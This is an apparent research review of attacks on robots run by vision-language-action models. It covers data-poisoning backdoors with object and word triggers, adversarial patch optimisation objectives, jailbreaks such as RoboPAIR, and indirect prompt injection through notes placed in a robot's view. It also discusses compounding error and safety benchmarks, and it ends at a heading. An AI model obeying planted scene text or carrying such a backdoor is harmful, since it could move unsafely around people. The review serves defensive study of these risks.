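# Backdoors and adversarial inputs in robots run by vision-language-action models: how a perception error becomes unsafe motion

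## How learned robots turn images and words into motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in everyday language and outputs movements for a robot. Most earlier robots ran on separate programs for perception, planning and control, which engineers built for a narrow set of jobs. A VLA does most of that work in one network. Its developers start with a model that handles pictures and text, then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. Robots run by VLAs have folded laundry, cleared tables and assembled boxes.

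The robot inherits the networks' known weaknesses. An attacker who tampers with the training recordings can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger, such as an object or a word, appears. An attacker can also tamper with the robot's surroundings or instructions while it works, creating an adversarial input that causes the model to make a mistake without any change to the model itself. Under either attack, the robot may drop what it holds or swing into someone, and unlike a chatbot's bad text, the movement can't be filtered out afterwards.

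### From a command to a movement

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the command "put the blue cup on the plate" as the everyday task for a physical robot arm in *AttackVLA*, a side-by-side test of attacks on vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA, a world action model and a language-model planner would each turn that command into motion differently.

A VLA takes the shortest route from images and words to motion. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model of that name with 7 billion parameters, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. A visual encoder cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector converts those lists into the form a language model uses to represent words. The language model, Llama 2, then processes the image patches and the command together. It outputs seven tokens (the units in which language models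 read and write text) without first writing out a plan that a person could inspect. A lookup step turns the tokens into seven numbers that specify a small shift and turn of the gripper and whether it should be open or closed. The robot's controller calculates how the joints must turn to produce that movement. The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on one graphics card.

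OpenVLA learned to do this by imitation, from 970,000 recorded demonstrations. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the usual training objective for such models, which is to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

over the demonstrations. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the function that maps what the robot observes to what it does next; $a_t$ is the action the human operator took at step $t$, $o_{\le t}$ the observations up to then, and $l$ the instruction. Training makes the recorded action more probable, whatever that action was. The formula contains no term for whether the action was safe or honest, which is why the recordings matter so much to an attacker.

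A world action model adds a forecast. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, define it as a policy that couples the choice of action with a prediction of what the robot will observe, where a VLA outputs the action alone. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) draws the boundary in much the same place. DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built at NVIDIA, starts from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Given the cup command, it generates a short stretch of video in which the gripper closes on the cup, together with the actions that would make the video come true. Ye and colleagues write the joint prediction as a product:

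$$\pi(o', a \mid o, c, q) = \pi(o' \mid o, c, q)\;\pi(a \mid o, o', q)$$

where $o$ stands for past and present images, $o'$ for future ones, $a$ for the actions, $c$ for the command and $q$ for the position of the robot's own joints. One network learns both factors. After the robot has carried out a batch of actions, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so that errors in the forecast do not pile up. The model produces about seven batches a second.

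Other designs in this family use two networks, one to predict the next scenes and one to find actions that reach them. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors in the predicted scenes can carry over into the actions. An attacker who can corrupt the predictions may therefore not need to attack the action network.

A language-model planner controls the motors less directly. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes how a general language or vision-language model breaks the command into ready-made steps, such as picking and placing, which separate controllers execute. For the cup, the planner might write a four-line program that finds the cup, grasps it, finds the plate and releases the cup. SayCan and Code as Policies were early systems of this type. The planner can do only what its library of skills allows, and errors can accumulate between the modules, as Ye and colleagues note.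 But the plan exists as text or code before anything moves, so other software can check it.

### The seven numbers and how a model produces them

Most attack studies use the same description of a movement. At each step the model outputs an action vector

$$a = [\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \Delta r_x,\ \Delta r_y,\ \Delta r_z,\ g]$$

with three changes of position, three changes of rotation and the state $g$ of the gripper. Each entry is one degree of freedom, meaning one independently controlled component of motion. The vector describes the gripper's movement relative to where it is now, so a wrong value in a single entry is enough to send the hand left instead of right or to open it too early. The convention is common without being universal: some models output the angles of the joints instead.

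One way to produce the vector is to turn it into something like text. RT-2, the Google DeepMind model for which Brohan and colleagues introduced the term VLA, divides the range of each continuous dimension into 256 equal bins and writes an action as a string of whole numbers, with an extra entry to signal that the task is over. The two models in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project that pooled robot recordings from many laboratories, use the same scheme. OpenVLA changes one detail. It places the bins between the 1st and the 99th percentile of the movements in its training data, so the width of a bin is

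$$w = \frac{q_{99} - q_{1}}{256}$$

and a few extreme movements in the recordings cannot stretch every bin and coarsen the control. Its developers then overwrote the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with these action bins. From there on, predicting a movement is the same operation as predicting a word.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, put the difference between neighbouring bins at about 0.007. An attack on a photo classifier succeeds as soon as the top label is wrong, but an attack that shifts a robot's action by one bin barely changes the arm's movement. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote attack objectives that measure how far the movement departs from the correct one, or in which direction.

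Some models encode actions as tokens without using plain bins. FAST, described in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), first compresses the actions with a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, and then merges frequent combinations into single tokens. In the AttackVLA comparison, Li and colleagues could not apply two of Wang's attacks to a model with FAST tokens, because those attacks are defined on bins. An attack's success on OpenVLA is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that it would work on models with another output format.

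The other common method, flow matching, has no bins. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used it at the robotics company Physical Intelligence to reach control rates of up to 50 actions a second. In training they take a demonstrated run of actions $A$ and blend it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the clean demonstration. The network learns, for any blend, the direction that leads back to the demonstration. When the robot is at work there is no demonstration, so the model starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the direction the network gives:

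$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^\tau + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o)$$

The observation $o$ contains two or three camera images, the instruction and the joint angles, so an attacker who alters an image changes all ten steps. Each run starts from different noise, so the same image can lead to slightly different movements. This is one reason to repeat a test many times before trusting its result.

Some newer models combine the two methods. *π*0.6* (2025) describes one that is trained with both action tokens and flow matching, and outputs 50 flow-matched actions a second. *CogACT2* (2026) still refines noise gradually, but its network predicts the clean actions directly instead of a direction towards them.

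Flow matching in these models produces an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the model predicts at once. The chunk is 50 actions long in π0 and 30 in CogACT2, but robots often execute only part of it before the model predicts again. In the set-up of *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), the model π0.5 predicts ten actions, the simulated arm carries out five, and the model then predicts ten more from a new image. All five actions are based on the earlier image, so one corrupted image can determine several movements. Corruption that begins while the robot is executing a chunk has no effect unless it lasts until the next prediction.

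### Where an attacker can get in

In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by the first point at which the attacker gains control, because the same technique can be used at several points. Attackers also differ in their access to the model, from white-box attackers, who know its weights, to black-box attackers, who see only its outputs or nothing at all. Five of the entry points involve the model or its inputs.

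| Way in | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recorded demonstrations or the instructions attached to them | A chance to add to or edit a dataset before training; no access to the finished model |
| Shared weights | The model file, before a user downloads it | Control over the training or the distribution of the model |
| Scene and sensors | Objects, printed patterns, light or sound around the robot | Physical proximity, and usually the weights of the target or of a similar model |
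| Instruction | The wording of the command | The channel through which the robot takes orders; some methods also need the weights |
| Text the robot reads | Signs, screens, labels, documents | A place to leave text where the robot will come across it |

Robot recordings are expensive, so developers pool them, which exposes training data to tampering. The Open X-Embodiment collection, which supplied training data for OpenVLA, had grown to more than 70 datasets with over 2 million recorded runs. CogACT2 draws 946,507 episodes from a single source. Nobody checks this many recordings by eye. If an attacker adds $M$ altered examples to $N$ clean ones, the poisoning rate is $M/(N+M)$, so ten altered episodes in a total of a thousand give a rate of 1 per cent.

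In AttackVLA, Li and colleagues tested a backdoor on a robot arm whose normal task was to follow the cup command. When a chosen object stood on the table and a chosen word appeared in the instruction, the poisoned model moved a piece of fried chicken instead. An attacker needs access to the training data to plant such a backdoor, and later needs access to the room or the instruction to present the trigger. The later access is unnecessary if the trigger turns up in ordinary use.

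An attacker who publishes a poisoned model controls all of its training, and so has more freedom than one who slips recordings into another team's dataset. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this danger for image classifiers when users outsource training or start from someone else's model. A backdoor in the paper's road-sign classifier still caused errors after the network was retrained for another task. This matters because users routinely fine-tune a downloaded VLA, training it a little further for their own robot and tasks.

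The standard example of an adversarial input is the adversarial patch, an alteration confined to one region of the image. Wang and colleagues placed a small colourful patch in the camera's view, and the robot arm failed at tasks it could otherwise do, although the model's weights were unchanged. Designing such a patch normally means using the weights to calculate which pixel changes move the output furthest from the correct one. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. Unlike an attack on a stored image, the patch must also keep working as the camera angle, distance and light change.

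The robot is supposed to take orders through the instruction, so an attacker who uses this channel is the user or someone who can pass for one. A jailbreak is an instruction worded so that a model does something it was trained to refuse. Liu and colleagues describe one jailbreak method, RoboPAIR, which automatically searches for wordings that get a robot to behave unsafely. For a jailbreak to cause unsafe motion, the model must comply, the planner must produce a workable plan, and the robot must have the skills and reach to carry it out.

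The term "jailbreak" fits planners better than it fits many VLAs. When RT-2 receives a robot task, for instance, its software restricts the output to valid action tokens, so the model cannot refuse in words. Attackers can still cause a wrong movement by inserting odd strings of characters into a VLA's instruction, but these strings are adversarial text inputs rather than jailbreaks because there is no refusal to bypass.

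Indirect prompt injection comes from someone other than the user. For example, a note beside the plate might tell the robot to put the cup in the bin, and the planner might treat the note as an order. The camera works and the model reads the words correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute the fault to misplaced authority, because the system lets an object in the scene change its task. A better camera or a more robust image encoder might help against an adversarial patch, but neither would help here. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or a password, only a way to place text in the robot's view or in a document that the robot will open.

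In ordinary hacking, someone who steals credentials, breaks into a cloud service or forges messages on ROS (the Robot Operating System, which the parts of many robots use to communicate) can send commands to the motors regardless of what the model outputs. In the five cases above, the network and the motor controllers work as intended, and the model itself issues the bad command. Ordinary hacking and attacks on the model overlap in experiments that edit pixels directly in the camera feed, because a real attacker would first have to break into that feed, whereas using a printed patch requires only a printer and access to the room.

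Researchers have studied some of these routes more than others. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to mid-August 2026, 29 involve cameras or other sensors and 29 involve the interface where the model's output becomes action, with some records counted under both. Only two involve the stored context and memory that a robot may consult. These figures count papers and don't measure how often anyone attacks a robot in practice.

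Adversarial inputs and backdoors are both older than VLAs. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) showed that a printed picture, placed anywhere in a scene, could make image classifiers ignore everything else and report a class the attacker chose. In the same year, Gu and colleagues built a backdoored classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a special sticker. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, also list a 2017 attack on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid research robot. Those attacks made machines misidentify what they saw. Networks that turn images directly into movement became targets only after RT-2 appeared in 2023 and OpenVLA made a capable model publicly available in June 2024. Wang and colleagues published their patches, among the first attacks on VLAs, that November.

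### LIBERO and the measures of success

Most of these studies run in LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots keep learning new tasks, and security researchers took it over. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations by human operators. Attack studies typically use 40 of them, in four suites of ten:

- Spatial asks the robot to put a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls in view that differ only in where they stand.
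- Object has a different thing to pick up and place in each task.
- Goal keeps the objects and the layout fixed and changes what the robot must do with them.
- Long, also called LIBERO-10, consists of longer tasks with several stages.

The simulator counts a run as a success when the scene meets a set of logical conditions. For the cup, the condition would be On(cup, plate), and the run ends once it holds. This makes scoring quick and consistent, but it leaves out much of what matters for safety. A run counts as a success even if the arm knocks over a bottle before putting the cup on the plate. A failed run scores the same whether the arm stops harmlessly or slams into the table.

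Clean success is the share of tasks that the robot completes with no attack or trigger present. A backdoor must leave this rate high, or users would notice a problem with the model. Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack reaches its goal. It depends on the goal, and AttackVLA separates three versions of this rate.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails its task in any way, and Li and colleagues compute its success rate as one minus the task success rate. They warn that this figure includes failures the model would have made anyway. In their physical tests, the backdoored model completed 60 per cent of its tasks without the trigger, so an attack with no effect would score 40 per cent. An untargeted rate is hard to interpret unless the task success rate without the attack is also reported.

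Static success is the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout. Targeted success requires the robot to carry out the attacker's chosen sequence of actions, and it is the hardest of the three to achieve. A robot that performs poorly will often fail to put the cup on the plate, but it will seldom pick up a different object and carry it to a chosen spot by accident. A high targeted rate is therefore strong evidence that the attacker is in control. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a model that struggles with its ordinary tasks will also struggle with the attacker's.

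All of these rates are based on a yes-or-no result for each trial. Wang and colleagues add a finer measure, normalised action discrepancy, which divides the error in each degree of freedom by the largest possible error for that degree of freedom, then averages the results. It ranges from zero, when the arm moves exactly as it should, to one, when every component is as wrong as the robot's limits allow.

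## How a perception error becomes unsafe motion

A robot's perception error changes what its camera sees next, because the mistaken movement shifts the gripper or a cup, whereas a photo classifier's error doesn't affect the next picture. In their survey of safety in embodied AI, Li and colleagues describe errors that pass down a chain, in which a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous actions. That description fits a language-model planner well, but a VLA looks again after every few movements, so its errors feed back into its later movements.

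If glare on the cup makes the model aim two centimetres too far left, the gripper can catch the rim and tip the cup over. The next image then shows a cup lying on its side, which few demonstrations contain, because developers train mainly on runs in which a person did the job properly. The model must still output seven numbers for its next movement, which is now more likely to be wrong too. The image after that may look even less like the training data, a process roboticists call compounding error.

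### How fast errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a ceiling on the damage, and it grows with the square of the length of the task. Let the task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. If $J$ is the total expected cost, then

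$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The $T$ is squared because the robot has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about $\epsilon$, and that mistake can affect up to $T$ remaining steps. After the mistake, the robot may be in situations the expert never met, where low training error guarantees nothing, so each remaining step may incur the full cost of 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow this fast.

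Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learned policy drive. An expert then supplies the correct action for every situation the policy got itself into, and the developers add these examples to the data and train again. The policy thus learns what to do after its own mistakes. If $\epsilon$ now stands for the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, the bound becomes

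$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can put things right within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. When nobody can undo the mistake, as with a dropped glass, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the advantage of corrective training disappears.

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, plain imitation can add up to $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ to the cost, out of a possible 100. Corrective training lowers this bound to $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, taking $u = 1$ and leaving out constants. If the task is twice as long, the bounds are 40 and 0.2. These are upper limits, and a policy may do much better than either.

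Both bounds assume that the error rate $\epsilon$ is an average over ordinary situations seen through an ordinary camera, and an attacker breaks that assumption. While an adversarial patch is in view, the error rate may be close to 1, however low it was on clean images. With $\epsilon = 1$, the first formula allows an extra cost of 10,000 in a task whose total cost cannot exceed 100, so it no longer limits anything. The attacker can also choose the timing and direction of the errors, and so can cause them when $u$ is large, such as when the gripper carries a glass past the edge of the table. Corrective training on clean images doesn't restore the guarantee, because the policy never trained on the attacker's images.

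The bounds have another weakness, even without an attacker. They count each action as right or wrong, which suits choosing tokens better than moving in space, where the robot almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that with continuous actions, the error during execution can exceed the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where small disturbances die away by themselves. The proof covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same kind of noise everywhere. In the paper's simulations, a policy that refines noise into actions, much as flow matching does, accumulated less error than plain imitation, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data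 Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also proposes executing actions in chunks, together with more varied demonstrations.

It is less clear how much compounding error explains about working robots. During a long action chunk, the arm moves without using new camera images, in some systems for half a second to a second. Developers often justify long chunks by saying that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this justification on a simulated furniture-assembly task. Measures against compounding error changed the best chunk length much less than changing the demonstrator did. Human demonstrators act partly from memory, and a policy that sees only the last one or two images can't imitate them unless it commits to a longer run of actions. Among policies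 given enough past images, those that used new images most often did best. Long chunks may therefore be avoidable, and shorter ones would also reduce the time for which one corrupted image can steer the arm.

### What a small steady error does in two seconds

Wang and colleagues put the gap between neighbouring action bins at 0.007. If a value of 1 moved the gripper 2 centimetres, a shift of one bin would move it 0.14 millimetres off course, too little to affect any household task.

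At 20 actions a second, a robot takes 40 actions in two seconds. If each is wrong by the same amount $b$ in the same direction, the total error is $40b$. A steady bias of one bin adds up to 5.6 millimetres, enough to spoil a precise insertion but probably not a grasp. A bias of ten bins, or 1.4 millimetres per action, adds up to 5.6 centimetres, and the gripper misses the cup or pushes over whatever stands beside it. If the ten-bin error flipped direction at random, the typical total would be only $\sqrt{40}\,b$, or about 9 millimetres. Ordinary errors partly cancel in this way, but an attacker can try to push every action in the same direction.

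The sum doesn't account for the robot correcting its own errors. A robot with working cameras can detect that the cup is sliding off centre and steer back, so a constant error in the motors may have little lasting effect. An attack through the camera can both cause an error and disrupt the correction.

### Taking the patch away

If the policy can steer back, it should recover once its images are clean again. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Patch Removal* with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions in chunks of eight, at 20 actions a second. They put a pre-optimised adversarial patch into the images from both of the robot's cameras. Success on LIBERO-Long fell from 91 to 9 per cent when the patch stayed in place for the whole run. It fell only to 80 per cent with a patch of random pixels of the same size and in the same place.

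Wu and colleagues then removed the patch partway through and let the unchanged policy continue on clean images. They counted from when the patch first shifted the model's actions clearly more than random pixels did, twice in a row. A fair comparison needs runs that resume from exactly the same point, but a standard LIBERO snapshot leaves out the gripper's current command, the last camera observation and some settings that fix where the furniture stands. Omitting the gripper's command alone could change the first resumed action by 0.148, or about 21 bins. The researchers therefore saved these quantities as well, and checked that a restored run repeated the original actions exactly.

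A robot might fail after an attack merely because something had blocked its view or because its actions had been wrong by a large amount. Three controls test these explanations, each with the same number of steps left as the attacked run:

- The random patch hides as much of the image as the adversarial one.
- The matched-size control uses no patch. It adds to the robot's actions an error as large as the one the adversarial patch caused, in a new random direction for each chunk.
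- The fixed-direction control adds errors of the same size but keeps one random direction for the whole run, like the steady bias in the drift example.

On LIBERO-Long, Wu and colleagues found these rates of recovery, in per cent:

| Chunks since the patch took effect | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Matched-size error | Fixed-direction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 92.2 |
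| 1 | 70.7 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| 5 | 36.2 | 95.7 | 89.9 | 87.0 |

Undisturbed runs from the same set all succeeded, so the robot had enough time to finish. After five chunks, or two seconds, the attacked runs recovered about 51 percentage points less often than runs with a fixed-direction error (95 per cent confidence interval 38 to 62 points, 69 matched runs). The gap appeared in all ten LIBERO-Long tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, 39.3 per cent of the attacked runs recovered after five chunks, compared with 85 to 93 per cent of the controls.

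The fixed-direction result qualifies the drift example. A steady push in a random direction did hardly more harm than one that kept changing, presumably because the policy steered back between chunks. The patch's errors also pointed in similar directions from one chunk to the next, but this consistency can't explain why they were so hard to undo. They may have been hard to undo because they pushed the arm away from what the task needed at that moment, which a random direction seldom does, but Wu and colleagues don't identify the mechanism.

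Every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, and no object left the work area. On LIBERO-Long, the attacked robot was in contact with the scene for an average of 8.9 steps, compared with 0.5 in undisturbed runs. The patch had left the robot in a poor position to finish on time, but there is no sign that it had wrecked the scene.

Recovery depended heavily on how soon the defence was switched on. Wu and colleagues trained a recovery adapter, a small add-on to the model, on situations that the attack had produced, using the unattacked policy's actions as the correct answers. They tested it on new patches, which stayed in view throughout. Without any defence, 7.7 per cent of attacked runs on LIBERO-Long succeeded. Switching the adapter on after one chunk, or 0.4 seconds, raised this to 47.4 per cent, but switching it on after five chunks raised it to only 20.5 per cent. Ordinary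 training on patched images did about as well (48.7 and 21.8 per cent), so the delay made more difference than the choice between these methods. Each figure rests on 26 starting situations, and the researchers chose when to switch the adapter on, whereas a real robot would first have to detect the attack.

The experiment ran in simulation and covers one kind of patch and two LIBERO suites. The patch was pasted at a fixed place in the image, whereas the wrist camera might see a printed one only briefly. A repeat on the original OpenVLA gave the same pattern, though the two models share most of their design. In that repeat, recovery after five chunks was 3.0 per cent for the adversarial patch and 42.4 per cent for random pixels.

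### Faults that nobody intended

Accidents can start the same loop. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, one at a time, and tested ten models. Three of them show the range, in per cent of tasks completed:

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
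| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |

A second camera on the wrist accounts for part of the difference. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT fell to 16.8 per cent when the main camera moved. Several models also performed well with extra objects on the table but failed when the target was in a new position. Fei and colleagues conclude that these models had learned where objects usually are more than what the objects are.

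Newer models do much better on this test. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its world action model scores 87.8 per cent across all seven kinds of change, 2.1 points more than π0.5, though it still has difficulty with changes of viewpoint. Results were worse on a different set of disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models under 22 disturbances at three strengths, in 93,800 runs including the undisturbed ones. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent, and π0.5, the best of the seven, reached 62.7 per cent. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which disturbances were tested.

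Partly blocking the camera's view did the most damage in that test, leaving the models with a third of their normal success on average. They kept 39 per cent with noise in the robot's reading of its own gripper position, and 48 per cent with a delay in carrying out commands. Results varied widely between models. Under the strongest motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept about 2 per cent of its normal success, while TBD-VLA kept 68 per cent. So bad blur can lower OpenVLA-OFT's task success about as far as Wu and colleagues' patch did, though the two test set-ups differ. Unlike an accident, an attack lets someone choose when the robot fails and, if the attack is targeted, what the robot does instead.

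Joint faults can also break the loop. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, left the images and the model unchanged and locked one joint of a simulated arm at a time. Average success for π0.5 fell from 96.6 to 48.4 per cent. Locking the second joint from the base made every task fail, while locking the sixth left success at 86.9 per cent. A locked joint puts some positions out of reach. Very high joint friction doesn't, but average success under it was still only 55.1 per cent. The arm moved less than the model had commanded, so the next image didn't match the commanded motion. When Jo and colleagues released a locked joint partway through a run, the robot recovered less often the longer the fault had lasted, as Wu and colleagues later found for patches. On a physical arm with one of two joints locked,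 π0.5 failed every trial of moving a bowl.

### A failed task is not the same as harm

Whether a wrong movement hurts anyone depends on factors that a success rate doesn't measure. Speed matters because the kinetic energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. The force and duration of contact also matter. A hand that can recoil from a knock is at less risk than one trapped against a table, which is why ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, separates brief from sustained contact. The risk also depends on what the gripper is holding and whether anyone is within reach, since a swing that misses a cup could break the finger of someone at the same workbench. Engineers can cap speed and force in the controller, whatever the model outputs.

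Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured some of these quantities in runs with no attacker. They checked each run against up to eight limits, including a contact force of 200 newtons (roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram object), a 5-millimetre shift of an object the robot should have left alone, and a 15-degree tilt of whatever it was carrying. Fifteen models completed more than 90 per cent of their LIBERO tasks, yet each broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 per cent of its runs. In a simulated kitchen, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs broke at least one limit.

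Fan and colleagues found a violation in 58 per cent of failed runs and 22 per cent of successful ones, so failed runs are more often unsafe, but many break no limit. Ranking models by success can therefore mislead about their safety. OpenVLA completed 69.4 per cent of its LIBERO tasks and stayed within the limits in 77.4 per cent of its runs, while GR00T-N1.7, a newer NVIDIA model, completed 94.2 per cent but stayed within them in only 72.0 per cent. But *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another benchmark, found that weaker models fail more dangerously than strong ones, and that changes to the scene or the images reduce safety far more than ordinary changes of wording.

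The gap between failing a task and moving unsafely is widest in a test of broken cameras. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) either turned a camera's image black or froze it on one frame. GR00T completed 8 per cent of its tasks with the wrist camera black from the start and none with the image frozen. The untargeted attack success rates would be similar, at 92 and 100 per cent. But at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3 per cent of runs with the black image and in 82 per cent with the frozen one. For π0.5, sustained contact forces above 100 newtons occurred in none of the runs with the black image and in 36 per cent of those with the frozen one.

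When a camera image freezes, the robot loses visual feedback, but the scene still looks normal. For the first 20 steps, the robot moved almost exactly as it would with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, its movements were unrelated to the normal ones, presumably because it kept reaching for a cup that never got closer in the frozen image. Black images more often led to dropped objects when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed.

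Repairs can also raise the success rate while making the robot less safe. When Suh and colleagues replaced the main camera's black image inside the model with an average of normal ones, π0.5's success rate rose from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent, but the share of runs in which it disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent. On a physical arm with the main camera black, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine it touched something it shouldn't have. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a success on real hardware can include unintended contact.

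The risk to people nearby is the hardest part to test, and the scenes in SafeVLA-Bench contain no people. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents between people and robots in which unexpected activation of the robot accounted for over 60 per cent. The simulated forces are also uncertain. On LIBERO, a contact force that exceeds its limit typically does so for a single control step, and Fan and colleagues warn that the physics engine smooths out such short impacts. In a small pilot on a physical arm, they reviewed video of 26 successful runs and judged four unsafe.

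## Adversarial patches and images during operation

The patch in Wu and colleagues' recovery tests came from a search. An attacker starts with a square of random pixels, measures how far the model's output deviates with the square in view, adjusts the pixels to increase the deviation slightly, and repeats this thousands of times. The model's weights stay fixed. All the calculation is done beforehand, so the finished patch can lie in the scene unchanged while the robot works.

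### One patch for many scenes

Because a patch must keep working as the view changes, attackers look for the one that does the most damage on average. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, write the problem as

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{k,s,\xi,\eta}\big[\ell(p;\,k,s,\xi,\eta)\big]$$

where $p$ is the colour of every pixel in the patch, $k$ the task, $s$ the scene at some moment of it, $\xi$ a random change in the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast, and $\eta$ the noise from which the model starts when it produces actions. The loss $\ell$ gets smaller as the model's output gets worse from the robot owner's point of view, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything in the subscript. In each round the attacker draws new scenes, pastes in the patch, runs the model and uses its weights to calculate how each pixel should change.

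The random changes simulate how a printed patch looks to the camera, at an angle and under uneven light. Studies differ in how realistic this simulation is. Wang and colleagues rotate and skew the patch at random. Liu and colleagues calculate how one flat square on the table would look from both of the robot's cameras, including which parts the arm or an object would hide.

### What counts as a wrong movement

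The usual loss for attacking a classifier rewards only a lower probability for the correct label. If the correct bin for a sideways movement is 128, this loss rewards a shift to the harmless bin 129 as much as a shift to bin 255, which moves the arm as far off course as one step allows. The three objectives of Wang and colleagues instead use the numerical action values that the bins represent.

Their largest-discrepancy objective pushes each attacked component towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, the attacker aims for −1. The model's top choice jumps from bin to bin, which gives the search no slope to follow, so the loss uses an average of all the bin values $v_b$, weighted by the probability $P_i(b)$ that the model gives each bin:

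$$\tilde a_i = \sum_b P_i(b)\,v_b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \big(\tilde a_i - a_i^{\text{far}}\big)^2$$

The wrong-direction objective deals only with the three changes of position. With $a$ as the correct movement and $\hat a$ as the movement under attack, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{\hat a\cdot a}{\|\hat a\|\,\|a\|} + \frac{\beta}{\|\hat a - a\|}\right]$$

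The fraction after $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. It equals 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so lowering the loss turns the gripper away from its goal. The $\beta$ term shrinks as the movements grow further apart.

In the third case, the attacker picks a value and trains the patch until the model outputs that value. Wang and colleagues chose zero, which is a command for the arm not to move along or rotate around one axis. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct action for this objective, whereas the other two need recorded demonstrations for comparison.

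To compare the results, Wang and colleagues used their normalised action discrepancy, the average error as a share of the largest possible one. For a set $I$ of components, with correct values $a_i$ and outputs $\hat a_i$,

$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|\hat a_i - a_i|}{\max\big(|a_i - a_i^{\min}|,\ |a_i - a_i^{\max}|\big)}$$

In the example above, the largest possible error is 1.2. If the attacked model outputs −0.4, the error is 0.6 and the discrepancy is 50 per cent.

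### What the patches did to OpenVLA

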